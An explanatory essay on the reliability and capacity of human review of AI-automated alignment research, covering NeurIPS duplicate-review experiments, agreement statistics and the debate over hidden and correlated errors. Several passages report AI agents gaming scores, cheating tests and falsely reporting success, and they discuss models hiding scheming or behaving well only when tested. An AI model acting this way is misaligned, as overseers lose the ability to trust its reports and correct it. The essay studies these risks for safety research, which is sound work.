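# The reliability and capacity of human review for automated alignment research

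## What is being reviewed, and what reliable review would require

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their builders and users intend. It produces very different kinds of work, from training methods to arguments about what an experiment means.

A training method might, for example, aim to reduce sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter users by praising weak essays or abandoning correct answers when a user objects. The researcher gives the model an extra round of training and tests it before and after on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule). If the share of sycophantic answers falls from 40% to 15% and the model's other abilities don't decline, the method worked, at least on that benchmark. Anyone with the code and the model can repeat the measurement.

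Arguments about what a test result implies are harder to check. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, makes one in a blog post, *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026). Over six months of 2025, Anthropic's models came to misbehave much less in automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour from another and a third grades the result. The models may have improved, or they may have become better at recognising tests and behaved well only when they thought they were being tested. Anthropic's researchers examined the models' internal workings to estimate how much test recognition mattered, and removed a set of training data that had encouraged it. Leike's best guess is that test recognition had some effect, but a small one compared with the real progress. That may well be right, but no score can settle it, so a reviewer has to judge whether the reasoning holds.

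Automated alignment research is alignment research in which AI agents, meaning language models that can run programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision, do much of the proposing, experimenting and writing. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike described the aim as handing over as many of alignment researchers' tasks as possible. In January 2026 he reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote almost all of the research code and did most of the reading of transcripts. In two later studies, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) and *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic gave agents a problem and left them to find their own methods. An agent of this kind is called an automated alignment researcher, or AAR.

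Developers want to automate alignment research mainly because they expect to run short of time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, warns in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that AI labour may greatly speed up the building of more capable AI, and that safety work will fall behind if it still depends on slow and scarce humans. There is also a hope of bootstrapping, because a system that does alignment research as well as the best people should be easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and could then help with the remaining work. The plan assumes that people can tell good alignment research from bad. Leike (2024), in the conference talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, claimed that judging such research is easier than producing it.

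### How review works

Peer review is the assessment of research by specialists who took no part in it. A journal editor usually sends a submission to two or three of them, then weighs their written reports and rejects the paper, accepts it or asks the authors to revise it. The same specialists often review the new version, and the rounds of revision can continue for months.

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, which review thousands of papers on a single schedule. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) describes the process at one of the largest. Several reviewers read each paper without knowing who wrote it. They rate its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They also state their confidence from 1 to 5. A reviewer who chooses 3, "fairly confident", also declares that they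 did not carefully check the mathematics and other details. Reviewers need not read the supplementary material, where authors put data and code. The authors then reply to the reviews but cannot revise the paper at this stage.

An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of submissions, leads the discussion that follows, decides which submissions to accept, and goes over the decisions with a more senior colleague. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our program".

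AI companies publish much less about how they check their own research. Colleagues read one another's code and drafts, and managers decide which results to build on, but there is no public equivalent of the NeurIPS handbook. In one published example, the first AAR study, Anthropic's staff found that some agents had gamed the scoring and disqualified those entries. Judgements about a whole model may be quite informal. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that they can rest implicitly on a survey of research staff.

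Reviewers also have different jobs in these settings. A conference has to choose which papers to accept, so it can reject a correct paper for lack of originality. A company that is about to train its next model based on a result mostly needs to know whether the result is true. Evidence about conference review therefore applies only partly to automated alignment research.

### Agreement, discernment and throughput

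"Reliable" could mean that reviewers agree with one another, that they catch errors, or that they get through the work in time. These are best measured separately, because a group of reviewers can do well on one and badly on another.

**Agreement** is how often independent reviewers of the same work reach the same verdict, or how close their verdicts are. NeurIPS has measured it by giving the same submissions to two committees. For alignment work, Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, others who had scored the same pair shared that preference 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussing the proposals with a colleague.

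Raw percentages can flatter reviewers when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two reviewers who each accept a quarter of papers at random will agree on 62.5% of them, mostly by both saying no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two reviewers agree on 75% of papers, kappa is (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.33, which is only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With chance agreement at 50%, the two figures from Baig and colleagues give kappas of 0.06 and 0.36.

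When reviewers give scores, a common measure is the reliability of a single rating, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the papers rather than between the reviewers. If the papers contribute a variance of 1 and the reviewers a variance of 3, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25. If the reviewers err independently, averaging their scores raises the reliability. Averaging three scores cuts the reviewers' variance to 1, which raises the reliability to 0.5.

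**Discernment** is how well reviewers separate sound work from flawed work. Describing it requires both sensitivity, which is the share of flawed papers that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound papers that the reviewer flags by mistake. For example, if 20 out of 100 papers contain a serious error, and a reviewer flags 12 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 sound ones, sensitivity is 12/20, or 60%, and the false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 10%. Neither number means much alone, since a reviewer could get 100% sensitivity by flagging every paper or a 0% false-alarm rate by flagging none.

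Even together, they do not determine what share of accepted work is flawed, because that also depends on what share of submitted work is flawed. In the example, 8 of the 80 papers that pass are flawed, or 10%. If half of the 100 papers had been flawed, the same reviewer would have passed 20 flawed papers and 45 sound ones, and 31% of the accepted papers would have been flawed. So a standard of review that works well enough for human research could fail for automated research if agents make serious errors more often.

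Reviewers can agree with each other and still fail to tell sound papers from flawed ones. Suppose five of ten papers report inflated results because the test questions leaked into the training data. Two reviewers don't check for leaks and judge the papers by how impressive the results are, so both accept the five flawed papers and reject the five sound ones. They agree on every paper, which gives them a kappa of 1, but their sensitivity to flaws is zero and their false-alarm rate is 100%.

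Disagreement between reviewers limits how accurate they can be on average. When two reviewers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong. Two reviewers who agree on only 53% of such questions cannot average more than 76.5% accuracy, even if they are right whenever they agree.

Agreement between reviewers is easy to mistake for accuracy. Baig and colleagues estimate the "accuracy" of expert researchers at 77% on their final benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals, which they had filtered for clear preferences. But the answer key for each pair is the preference of one confident researcher, so the 77% measures agreement, not how often the preferred project would have turned out better.

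**Throughput** is how much work a group of reviewers can assess in a given time at a given standard. The definition includes the standard because reviewers can always go faster by checking less. In the study by Baig and colleagues, each researcher had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals and then spent 60 minutes discussing them with a colleague. Four researchers judged every proposal, so the 15 proposals took ten hours of expert time, or 40 minutes each. The proposals were plans, with no results or code to check. For finished papers, NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) set a review period of four weeks. On the production side, Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), the technical report on Anthropic's first AARs, that thousands of agents in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours.

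Assigning more reviewers to each paper would make the average score steadier, but the same pool of people could then review fewer papers. Using three reviewers per paper instead of one, which doubled the reliability in the example above, cuts the number of papers they can review by two thirds.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and safety assessments

How well reviewers can do depends heavily on what they are judging. In his 2024 talk, Leike singled out fuzzy tasks, which may have no one crisp, correct answer. His examples included deciding which of two chatbot replies is better and whether an agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. Bowkis and colleagues, who credit an essay Leike wrote later that year, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets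 them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though hardly anyone could write down rules for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement on it is systematically wrong. People's errors on these tasks lean the same way, so averaging over more reviewers does not remove them. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium of light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely but wrongly agreed that it existed, and physicists gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

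For alignment, the most consequential product of this kind is an overall safety assessment, an estimate from all the available evidence of how likely a model is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues ask specifically how likely it is that the model is not pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment can be a risk report, a compilation of experiments or simply one person's judgement.

A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its reviewers have to check each piece of evidence and the steps that lead from the evidence to the conclusion.

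| Task in alignment research | Place on the scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for an experiment | Crisp | Tests show whether the code works |
| Raising a model's score on a fixed benchmark | Crisp | The score measures success directly |
| Deciding whether a transcript shows misbehaviour | Fuzzy | Careful readers can differ over what counts |
| Choosing the better of two research proposals | Fuzzy, perhaps hard to supervise | Experts' first judgements agree barely more often than chance |
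| Judging what a test result implies about real use | Hard-to-supervise fuzzy | Nobody can safely stage the dangerous situations and watch |
| Combining many related results into an overall safety assessment | Hard-to-supervise fuzzy | Results may share a hidden assumption and fail together |

The last two placements come from Bowkis and colleagues. The fourth is debatable because they count steering a whole body of research as hard to supervise, and choosing between proposals is a small part of that.

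Researchers disagree about how much of the field lies towards the bottom of this table. Carlsmith thinks that a lot of alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, and worries mostly about conceptual work that has neither experiments nor proofs to support it. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike calls automated alignment research as a whole "a hard fuzzy task", but he adds that several areas already have usable measures of progress and that decisions of taste take up only a small fraction of his colleagues' research time. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even apparently crisp tasks are full of small judgement calls. An agent that searches a model for misbehaviour must choose which behaviours to look for and how to present what it finds, and those choices affect what people later conclude. Time spent seems a poor guide to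 how much such decisions matter, because a five-minute decision about what a benchmark represents can determine whether months of measurements mean anything.

The type of task also limits what experimenters can learn about the reviewers. A crisp task has an answer key, so sensitivity is simple to calculate. On a hard-to-supervise task, experimenters can still measure how often reviewers agree and how many papers they get through, but they have no independent list of which papers were wrong. One workaround is to introduce a flaw deliberately and see which reviewers notice it. Leike described this method in his talk but cautioned that it is quite difficult to make such flaws resemble naturally occurring ones.

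## The theoretical argument that reviewers will miss errors in automated alignment research

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the AI agents doing alignment research aren't trying to deceive anyone, a developer could conclude from a large and convincing body of their work that a dangerous model is safe. They set aside the danger that agents might one day sabotage the research on purpose.

They imagine a developer that builds a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Each agent works with human researchers to align its successor, and together they estimate how likely the successor is to be scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps align the next agent. People delegate more of the work in every round. The research agents are honest, at least at the start,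 but the models they study may not be.

If the agents and their human colleagues find no way to align the next model, the developer at least knows that it has failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a developer that has failed and doesn't know it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable model would behave well if it had a real chance to do serious harm. Researchers measure substitutes, such as answers to honesty tests or signals inside the model, and then judge how much these reveal.
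2. Human judgement on such questions is systematically wrong in places.
3. Developers train agents partly on human judgements of their work. The agents therefore pick up the same mistakes, and human reviewers tend to miss them.
4. Errors of this kind are harder to spot in AI research than in human research.
5. Experience will not reliably expose the errors before the developer deploys a dangerous model.

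How far agents learn their reviewers' mistakes depends on how developers train them. If developers reward an agent only when a computer accepts its proof, human misjudgement has little effect on what it learns. But no computer can check what an honesty test implies about how a model will behave outside the test, so developers must either train agents on human judgements or hope that skill at checkable tasks carries over.

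### Why errors in AI research may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons, and the evidence behind them is uneven.

**Optimisation for approval.** Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to the people judging it. It discourages only the errors they notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss.

Suppose 100 draft papers contain ten obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and ten subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers will catch about half of the 20 errors. If training then removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, one obvious error and nine subtle ones will remain, and equally careful reviewers will catch only 18% of those.

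On these numbers, the research still improves, because about eight errors get past the reviewers instead of ten. The research gets worse if training also teaches agents to disguise errors, for instance by writing up weak results persuasively. If eight of the ten obvious errors became subtle and none disappeared, about 16 would get through. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to get harder to spot as training continues, but they have no measurements showing whether this would outweigh the reduction in errors.

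Bowkis and colleagues do cite data on agents misreporting their work. On coding tasks that cannot be done honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both figures come from the developers' April 2026 documents. They are good evidence that agents pass off bad work as good when a task is too hard, but not that reviewers fall for it. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

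AI agents may make mistakes that human researchers would be unlikely to make, so a reviewer might not think to check for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Less obvious clues could have the same effect. Experiments have found that language models can recognise their own writing, so a model might use features that no human reader would see to tell that another model wrote the test.

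The experiments support only the claim about recognition. The claim that reviewers would overlook the resulting errors is an inference, and a strange mistake can also be obvious. Reviewers will probably learn to look for common mistakes, as they have learned to look for leaked test questions, although a new model may make new ones.

**Correlated outputs.** Copies of one agent share the same weights (the model's internal numbers, set during training), the same training data and any bias in the system that rewarded them, whereas human research groups differ in their training, tools and opinions. If one copy misreads a kind of result, the others probably will too. Researchers could measure how strongly this sharing correlates the copies' research errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give no figure.

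**Volume.** Agents that produce more research also produce more errors in total, and reviewers under pressure to keep up may check each paper less carefully. The support for this comes from outside alignment, from a medical-informatics review of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on automated advice. A larger body of evidence can also contain more hidden connections between results.

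The argument for a method of aligning a superintelligence might depend on concepts that humans lack, or on patterns that an AI has learned from more data than anyone could read. Reviewers could not find an error in such an argument by reading it. This claim is about future systems, so there can't be much data on it yet. Formal proofs are an exception, because a computer can check a proof that no person understands, but people must still decide whether the theorem describes what they care about.

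Agents may eventually design the metrics for success as well. People mostly choose the metric now, and agents try to raise the score, as in Anthropic's first AAR study. If an agent designs a metric with a subtle flaw, every later study that optimises for it will inherit the flaw.

The data show that agents make serious errors and sometimes hide them. But the argument needs a comparison with human research, and that comparison rests almost entirely on reasoning rather than data.

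### Why trial and error may not be enough

Scientists have often shared mistaken beliefs, as physicists did about the aether, but physics has still progressed. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this to iteration, in which physicists build on a hypothesis and revise it when later experiments contradict it. This process works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

The decisive experiment in alignment research is dangerous, because a developer can only find out for certain whether a powerful model would cause a catastrophe by giving it the opportunity. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, the developer gives the model that opportunity unknowingly, and the harm may come before anyone can correct the assessment. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". Capabilities researchers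 rarely face them, because they can train a model, look at its scores and try again if the scores are bad.

Alignment researchers do get some feedback. If a fix for sycophancy fails, users will soon notice the flattery, and little harm is done. Researchers can also test methods on weaker models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch because they state their intentions in their written reasoning. Trial and error should therefore correct many individual findings. But a safety assessment depends on the judgement that findings from safe settings will hold in a dangerous one, and trial and error can't directly test that.

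### How sound papers can add up to a wrong conclusion

The errors discussed so far are within single pieces of research, such as a wrong conclusion from an honesty test. Bowkis and colleagues call these output-level failures. They also describe aggregation-level failures, in which every paper is correct and its uncertainty is fairly stated, but the mistake comes from combining them.

In their example, ten papers each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten lose their value as evidence.

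Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a 0.9 chance of a favourable result if the model is safe and a 0.3 chance if it isn't. One favourable paper then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9/0.3, or 3. If the papers are independent, ten favourable ones multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049.

Now suppose the papers share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, whether or not the model is safe. If it is false, the tests can't tell safe models from unsafe ones, and each paper has a 0.9 chance of a favourable result either way. The chance of ten favourable papers is then:

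- if the model is safe: 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35
- if the model is unsafe: (0.9 × 0.3^10) + (0.1 × 0.9^10) ≈ 0.035

The first number is only about ten times the second, so the ten papers multiply the odds of safety by about 10. If the odds were even before the papers, the chance that the model is unsafe is now about 1 in 11. Treating the papers as independent would put it at about 1 in 59,000.

| Favourable papers | Factor if independent | Factor with the shared assumption |
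|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 81 | 9 |
| 10 | 59,049 | just under 10 |
| 100 | about 5 × 10^47 | just under 10 |

Papers after the fourth barely help. However many papers the agents write, the factor can never exceed 10, which is 1 divided by the chance that the assumption is false. Evidence that rests on a different assumption helps much more. If five of the ten papers relied on one assumption and five on another, each with an independent 10% chance of being false, the ten together would multiply the odds by about 93.

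A reviewer who checked each paper separately might find no errors, because each paper would be sound on its own. The reviewer in this example knows what assumption the papers share and how likely it is to fail, but Bowkis and colleagues expect some connections between papers to be unknown. They also point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, so comparing papers in pairs would not be enough. The connections can also change. For example, many papers may reasonably assume that a model can't manipulate its own training, and they would all fail at once if a later model learned how.

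A developer could avoid much of the arithmetic by relying on a few key papers chosen by an agent. But then the assessment depends on the agent's judgement about which papers matter, which is also difficult to check.

### Starting with work that people can test

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he trusts people's record of judging experimental science. He attributes that record to experiments, which keep testing scientists' ideas, and to reliable ways of checking mathematics. Alignment researchers are unusually well placed to experiment because they can look inside a model as well as watch what it does, and many of their experiments run at the speed of a computer. In philosophy, or in forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to think and argue, and they disagree for a very long time.

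His proposal is to automate the testable research and use it to learn how to evaluate the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities, who can't judge string theory well themselves, reach the same results with the AI's help. Since the researchers already know the results, they can tell which supervision methods work. They could also train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still mark. Its performance on the harder problems would give them some idea of how it would do on problems too hard to mark.

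This answers much of the argument. Carlsmith's immediate aim is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best people, so its reviewers should rarely see arguments that no human could follow. Testable work can also check shared assumptions directly. In the example above, an experiment that cut the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1% would raise the limit on the evidence from 10 to 100, which no number of extra papers could do.

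The weak point is the step from questions with known answers to questions without them. String theorists can check whether the AI reproduced their result, but nobody can check in the same way whether an assessment of a powerful model was right, at least not before the developer has to act on it. As Bowkis and colleagues note, researchers can't directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task if they can't evaluate performance on that task.

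Carlsmith also replies that evidence often supports confident predictions about untested cases. For example, before he hands his acquaintance Bob a butcher's knife, he can be sure that Bob won't stab him with it. That seems right about Bob, but people have a lot of experience with other people and knives and none with the first AI of a new kind. Carlsmith accepts that an AI might subvert the tests and considers this a crucial problem.

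He also grants that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. In a reply to commenters, Carlsmith says that by default he would expect alignment to be about as hard to automate as other sophisticated work, but that the problems of evaluation give him a reason to think otherwise. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much testable research can make the final judgement easier than about whether that judgement is hard.

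### Handing over in stages

Joshua Clymer (2025), in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, suggests that human researchers should aim to build AI agents at least as capable and trustworthy as themselves and let those agents handle what comes next, so that humans need not evaluate the most advanced work. For example, an AI that faithfully simulates a researcher working for three months creates and checks one that simulates six months of work. The six-month version does the same for twelve months, and so on up to decades, so no agent has to judge a successor very different from itself.

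In the comments on the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of plans to have AI solve alignment, objected that the process starts from bad data. He imagined a foundation that holds essay contests on what it is getting wrong about AI, whose judges always pick a reassuring essay. An AI trained on those verdicts would learn to reassure the judges. Clymer agreed that training a model to tell people what they want to hear would fail. But he argued that when each step is small, the main danger is an agent that fakes good behaviour until it gets more responsibility, and that researchers have a realistic chance of detecting the deception.

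Another commenter asked how researchers would know whether they had removed a model's deception. If they train the model until a detector stops finding deception, they may have removed it or only taught the model to hide it. Clymer suggested using one detector in training and a different one to check the result. Someone else in the thread recommended using a detector only to choose between training methods, never as a training target. That is standard practice in machine learning and should reduce the problem, but researchers who keep trying methods until one passes can still end up with a model whose deception the detector misses.

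This exchange is mostly about deception, but Bowkis and colleagues assume that the research agents are honest. Small steps help against honest mistakes only if some later agent can recognise them. Clymer hopes that a varied population of agents would notice and repair one another's faults, which seems plausible for faults that differ between agents. But if the three-month researcher wrongly believes that a certain test reveals scheming, a faithful six-month simulation will probably believe it too. Every agent in the series would then approve its successor based on the same mistaken belief.

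Clymer also expects people to check large bodies of AI work by sampling. They would read the main argument, pick some of its assumptions, and check the records to see whether the agents had considered a particular objection. Sampling is a sensible way to find errors that are each confined to one place, provided there are enough of them. It would help little with the ten papers above, because every sample would look sound.

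He expects developers to train agents mostly on generated tasks with known answers, and to add some supervision of harder work at the end. He did not mean the simulations as a literal plan. The approach he expects again raises the question of whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a more cautious version, in which developers trust AI fully with some tasks and keep it under control on others. A developer could hand over coding long before it handed over decisions about deployment. This limits the harm any one mistake can do, but whoever makes the deployment decision will still have to interpret evidence that AI produced.

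### The same faults in human research

Human researchers also want approval, and they share teachers, methods and fashionable ideas. Some of their papers turn out to be wrong. If hidden errors and correlated evidence were enough to rule out automated alignment research, they might rule out human alignment research as well.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has these faults, and claim only that AI research is likely to have them more severely. Carlsmith points out that reviewers usually have good reason to think a colleague was trying to get the work right, but may have much less reason to think so about an AI. Reviewers rely on that belief as well as on what is on the page. A review that works tolerably well among colleagues could therefore miss more errors when an AI did the work, even if the reviewer is just as careful.

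It is still unclear how much worse AI research is than human research, if at all. Agents' work is easier to review in some ways, because developers can record everything an agent does, rerun its work and ask a second agent to repeat an analysis from scratch. Few human researchers would accept this. An experimenter could plant the same errors in human and AI papers and compare how many of them reviewers find in each, but this would leave out the errors that agents make naturally, which are the ones reviewers would need to catch.

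If human alignment research is just as unreliable as automated research, that is a reason to doubt safety assessments written by people too. It doesn't make those written by agents more trustworthy, but it does weaken the case for preferring slow human research to fast AI research of similar quality.

### Trusting AI research less

Some readers objected that people won't believe AI research as readily as the paper assumes. Managers trust a new contractor's work less than their own, and researchers who know that AI papers contain undetected errors will give each paper less weight. On this view, much of the research would probably be wasted, but the developer wouldn't become wildly overconfident. It might learn only as much from millions of AI papers as from thousands of good human ones.

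This is a good objection to the idea that reviewers would take every paper at face value, but discounting each paper works less well when the evidence is correlated. Suppose a cautious reader lets each of the ten papers multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 3. Together they still multiply the odds by about 58, when the correct factor is 10. A discount to 1.26 per paper would give the correct factor for ten papers, but for 100 papers it would give about ten billion, when the correct factor is still 10. Reviewers would need to limit how much a whole group of papers can count for, which requires knowing which papers belong together.

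Another drawback of heavy discounting is that people learn little from the evidence and so stay close to what they believed before. An executive who was already confident that a model was safe could read the research sceptically, learn almost nothing from it and deploy the model anyway.

Another objection is that the paper treats too much of the work as a matter of judgement. Engineers who verify physical systems, such as self-driving cars, have methods for listing the situations that matter and measuring how many of them their tests have covered. Alignment researchers could do the same, which would turn part of the vague question of whether they have tested enough into a number that reviewers can check. Reviewers would still have to notice when the list left out an important kind of situation, and the number would be of little use for a model that behaves differently when it knows it is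 being tested.

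## Experiments in which the same work is judged more than once

The organisers of NeurIPS have twice sent the same papers to two committees that worked separately, and then compared the decisions.

### The two NeurIPS experiments

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back on the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's programme chairs in 2014. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions and split the reviewers into two groups at random, then assigned the area chairs by hand so that both groups had the right expertise. Each of the 170 papers went through the whole review process twice, and its authors replied to both sets of reviews. Four papers dropped out.

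Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe repeating the 2014 experiment in 2021, when NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions. They duplicated a random 10% of the papers, assigned twice the usual number of reviewers to each, and split those reviewers at random between the two copies. The committees didn't know that their papers had duplicates, whereas the area chairs in 2014 did. When the first reviews went out, 882 duplicated papers were still under review.

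| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both committees rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

Experiments in 2014 and 2021 found that if NeurIPS had rerun its review with different reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. The 2014 figure is imprecise because each committee accepted only about 40 papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the share of accepted papers that would survive a rerun could be from 38% to 64%. The 2021 experiment was five times larger and gave nearly the same result. These results show no sign that review got noisier as the conference grew, although many researchers had complained that it was.

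Kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, which is high here because both committees reject most papers. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. In 2021 the committees accepted 206 and 195 of the 882 papers. Committees accepting papers at random at those rates would disagree on 35.1% of them. The observed disagreement was 23.0%, so kappa is just under 0.35. The same calculation for 2014 gives 0.33. Rounding the 2021 acceptance rates up to a quarter would raise chance disagreement to 37.5% and kappa to 0.39.

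The kappa of 0.35 may be slightly too high. The 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues count these as agreements, although neither committee made a final decision on them. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining 764 papers, and kappa for those papers is 0.31. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, an earlier blog post by the same researchers, notes that authors mostly withdrew papers that both committees were likely to reject, so the best estimate probably lies between 0.31 and 0.35.

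Some of the disagreement was about borderline papers. Area chairs could mark a decision as one they would be willing to change. If an acceptance that could be moved down counts as agreeing with a rejection, and a rejection that could be moved up counts as agreeing with an ordinary acceptance, disagreement drops from 23% to 16%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and received answers about 99 of the 203 split decisions. Respondents called the paper borderline in 48% of the answers, stood by their own committee in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%.

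In some of the split decisions, one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or a faulty method, that the other missed. These cases matter most for alignment research. NeurIPS normally accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, but it rejected four because the other committee had found what the organisers judged to be a fatal flaw. In two more cases, the committees argued over whether a flaw was fatal. These six cases don't show how often reviewers miss errors, because errors that both committees missed would not appear in the results.

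Agreement within a committee was also a weak sign that its decision was reliable. For 24 papers, every member of one committee favoured acceptance and every member of the other favoured rejection. An area chair who saw only one of those committees would have had no sign that the decision was in doubt.

One weakness of the experiment is that authors didn't put equal effort into their two sets of replies. Some told the organisers that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the higher scores, and for 50 papers the authors commented on that copy alone. This could have made the committees disagree more. It may also help explain why the committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers but 25.8% of the others.

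The effect on disagreement was probably small. NeurIPS eventually accepted only two of those 50 papers, so they can account for very few of the split decisions. The committees also differed before the authors had replied. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when the first reviews went out and 0.586 after weeks of replies and discussion.

### Choosing the best papers

Most accepted papers at NeurIPS appear as posters. The organisers pick a few for more prominent treatment as "spotlights" and fewer still for talks, called "orals". In 2021 the two committees agreed no more often about accepting each other's spotlights than about accepting each other's posters. They chose 25 and 23 spotlights, with three in common. Each committee rejected 13 of the other's spotlights outright, which comes to 54% overall, compared with 51% for posters. The committees chose six orals between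 them, and the other committee accepted each of these papers as a poster. That is encouraging, but six papers are too few to tell much.

Beygelzimer and colleagues used the area chairs' notes to work out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Kappa | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
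| Only orals and spotlights | 3.1% | 0.08 | 88.8% |
| All except those marked as possible to move down | 16.0% | 0.25 | 63.2% |
| As decided in 2021 | 22.7% | 0.35 | 50.6% |
| Also rejections marked as possible to move up | 34.4% | 0.35 | 42.7% |

A stricter conference would make more arbitrary decisions, while a more lenient one would be about as consistent as now, relative to chance. This is probably because reviewers can tell weak papers from decent ones but struggle to rank the good ones. Spotlight selection may also be unusually subjective, because the organisers consider how many people a paper would interest as well as its scores.

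If a developer asked reviewers to pick the few most important results from a large body of AI-written research, the selection might also depend heavily on who the reviewers were.

Neither experiment asked reviewers to score soundness separately, and people who only had to decide whether a result was true might agree more often. But reviewers in 2021 also had to flag papers that raised ethical concerns, which is a narrower question than overall quality, and the two committees rarely flagged the same papers. One flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to uncertainty about which papers reviewers were supposed to flag, so a narrow question helps only if reviewers understand it in the same way.

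### How much of a score is one reviewer's opinion

Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the inconsistency in the scores. Their model splits each score in 2014 into three parts:

score = shared quality + reviewer's bias + individual opinion

Cortes and Lawrence split each review score into three parts. Shared quality is the same for everyone who reviews the paper. Bias is a reviewer's tendency to be harsh or generous with every paper. Individual opinion is how much more or less a reviewer likes a particular paper than the other two parts would predict. From about 6,000 scores, they estimated the variances of these parts as 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively.

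"Shared quality" is whatever the reviewers of a paper have in common, so a prejudice that they all held would count towards it.

Because most reviewers score several papers, the organisers can estimate how harsh each one is and correct for it. After this correction, the variance in scores is 1.28 + 1.27, or 2.55, and shared quality accounts for 1.28, or 50%, of it. This is the basis for the finding that reviewers' scores are half subjective. Without the correction, the share would be 1.28/2.79, or 46%, so the correction is worth making but helps only a little.

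Averaging several reviewers should help more. If a single rating has reliability r, and reviewers err independently, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.50 and three reviewers, this is 1.5/2, so the average scores from two separate committees should have a correlation of about 0.75. The correlation in 2014 was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065, so the prediction is about three standard errors too high.

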